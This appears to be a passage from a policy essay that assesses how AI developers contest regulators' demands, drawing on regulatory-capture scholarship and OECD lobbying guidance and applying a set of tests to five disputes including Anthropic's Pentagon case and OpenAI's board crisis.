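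OpenAI wrote an exception into its policy in advance. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says that the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, presumably because strict safeguards achieve less once people can get something just as dangerous elsewhere. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

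Announcing an exception beforehand is more honest than making one under pressure. But public acknowledgement is the only condition outsiders could easily verify, and OpenAI would judge the others itself. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would determine how far the rest could lower their safeguards.

If a developer objects that stopping alone would put it at too great a disadvantage, that is a reason for the overseer to require every developer to stop. Outsiders can test whether the objection is sincere by seeing whether the developer supports such a rule.

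The easiest way to pass this test is to promise very little. Anthropic, for instance, describes the public goals in its new safety roadmap as "nonbinding". A broken promise should therefore count against a company, but a company should get little credit for not having broken one.

### How the tests compare with existing standards

People who distrust a developer's resistance often call it regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that observers make this accusation far too easily. They would require three things:

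- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

An industry's benefit from a policy doesn't prove that the policy was meant to serve the industry, because the benefit could be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

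The American scheme for reviewing models shows how demanding this standard is. President Trump scrapped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected, and his June 2026 order allows up to 30 days. Policy moved in the industry's favor after it acted, but a critic would still have to show that the longer review would have served the public better, and that the leaders knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes that elected politicians have passed. That could work for the EU's AI Act, but Congress has passed no comparable statute.

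Carpenter and Moss need evidence of intent because they want to explain why a policy changed. The nine questions don't require it, since a developer with no bad intentions may still have no right to ignore an order. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new version of it, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. A developer may therefore be right that its rivals have captured the regulator, but if the capture is weak, the developer has grounds for reforming the regulation rather than abolishing it.

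The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) treats lobbying as a legitimate part of public decision-making, but warns against "covert, deceptive or misleading evidence or data". It advises governments to publish who lobbied whom, on what subject and with which documents. If the American government had published such a record of its calls with Anthropic in June, outsiders would know much more about what each side said. The OECD also wants companies' lobbying to match their own commitments on responsible business conduct, a standard close to the test of a firm's promises.

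The OECD's principles help less once an overseer has given an order. They don't cover whether a company obeys while it lobbies, and they exclude legal advice and representation in court and administrative proceedings. They are also recommendations, mostly to governments, so companies can ignore them. Transparency International's *Statement on the revised Recommendation of the OECD council* welcomes the revision but adds that governments must apply it in ways that make influence more equal. A large developer could disclose every meeting with officials and still get far more meetings than its critics do.

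In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about AI policy with experts, approaching nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and measures that officials consider, as a way industry influences policy. They named direct advocacy in 13 and "information management", such as withholding facts about a model, in nine. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy had been captured. They worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. The sample was small, the interviewer showed interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, and American policy has changed a great deal since.

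These tests can miss agenda-setting. A firm that helped write the measure of danger can be open, specific and consistent in a later dispute and still win because the measure suits it. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with its partners could have this effect even if everyone involved is honest. Tran and colleagues cite a related argument by Yew and Judge (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that haste increases this risk, because lawmakers who know they are ignorant turn to experts with a stake in the answer.

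*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. It does not claim to measure how much capture occurs, and successful secret lobbying rarely gets into the news. One of its two most common categories includes both breaking the law and offering contentious interpretations of it. These deserve different treatment, because a company that argues for a doubtful reading of copyright law before a judge is behaving much better than one that quietly ignores the law.

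### The tests applied to five disputes

| Dispute | Open, and complied while arguing? | Overseer kept its power? | Specific claim that outsiders can check? | Same standard for rivals and itself? | Fair channel available and used? | Who suffers if the firm is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes, after first turning down a request | Yes | Partly; results on harder tasks unknown | Apparently | No quick appeal; it negotiated | Hackers' victims, but only until it complied |
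| Pentagon | Open; refused a customer's terms | Yes | Partly; the Pentagon could test reliability | Kept its own limits; view of rivals' unknown | Yes, two courts, which disagreed | Soldiers, if no other supplier will do |
| OpenAI's board | Open revolt; earlier candour disputed | No | No, on either side | Unknown | No inquiry first; staff threatened to leave | The public |
| Meta and the Code | Open; the Code was voluntary | Yes | Partly; lawyers can compare Code and Act | Unknown | Yes; the Commission can still judge its compliance | People in the EU, until the Commission acts |
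| Grok | Partly; slow, incomplete changes | Yes | No; Musk alleged censorship | Unknown | Yes, and used in part | People in the photographs |

A specific claim that outsiders can reproduce makes it more likely that the developer is right. Openness, compliance and the use of a fair channel make its conduct acceptable even if it turns out to be wrong. A developer can easily do well on one of these counts and badly on the other, so overseers should not add up the favourable answers. An overseer with only an hour to decide should ask who would suffer from a mistake and whether the developer will hold the model back in the meantime.

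Meta made a prediction that was hard to check, but it only declined to sign the voluntary Code, and a company doesn't need a very good argument for that. Meta claimed that the Code went further than the Act. That could be true even if, as Birhane and colleagues complain, the drafters, with industry taking part, had already weakened the Code until its protections for human rights were optional.

The tests conflict most sharply over OpenAI's board. The directors had dismissed Altman without giving examples or holding a full inquiry, so the staff had good reason to object and to demand an inquiry. They had much less reason to demand that the directors resign, because any later board that considers blocking a release will remember what happened to this one. Still, employees have a right to leave a company they think is badly run, and if the directors were willing to see OpenAI destroyed over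 a mistake, keeping them also carried a serious risk. An independent inquiry, with the directors staying on until it reported, would have addressed the unfairness without forcing them out first.

Anthropic behaved well in the Pentagon dispute, but a mistake by either side could have hurt other people. Soldiers lost a useful tool if Claude was reliable enough, and people it wrongly identified as targets might have died if it wasn't. If the Pentagon had had no other supplier, Anthropic would have needed much stronger evidence that Claude was unreliable.

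Anthropic's objection in the Fable case could be legitimate even if it was wrong. If a laboratory found next year that Amazon's technique unlocked everything Mythos could do, Anthropic would have misjudged the danger, and its decision to turn down the first request would look much worse. Its public objection after the order would still have been acceptable, because by then the model was off the market.

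The company behind Grok met some of the tests, since X answered Ofcom on time and the regulators kept their powers. But meeting a deadline matters little while the product is still hurting people who never agreed to use it.
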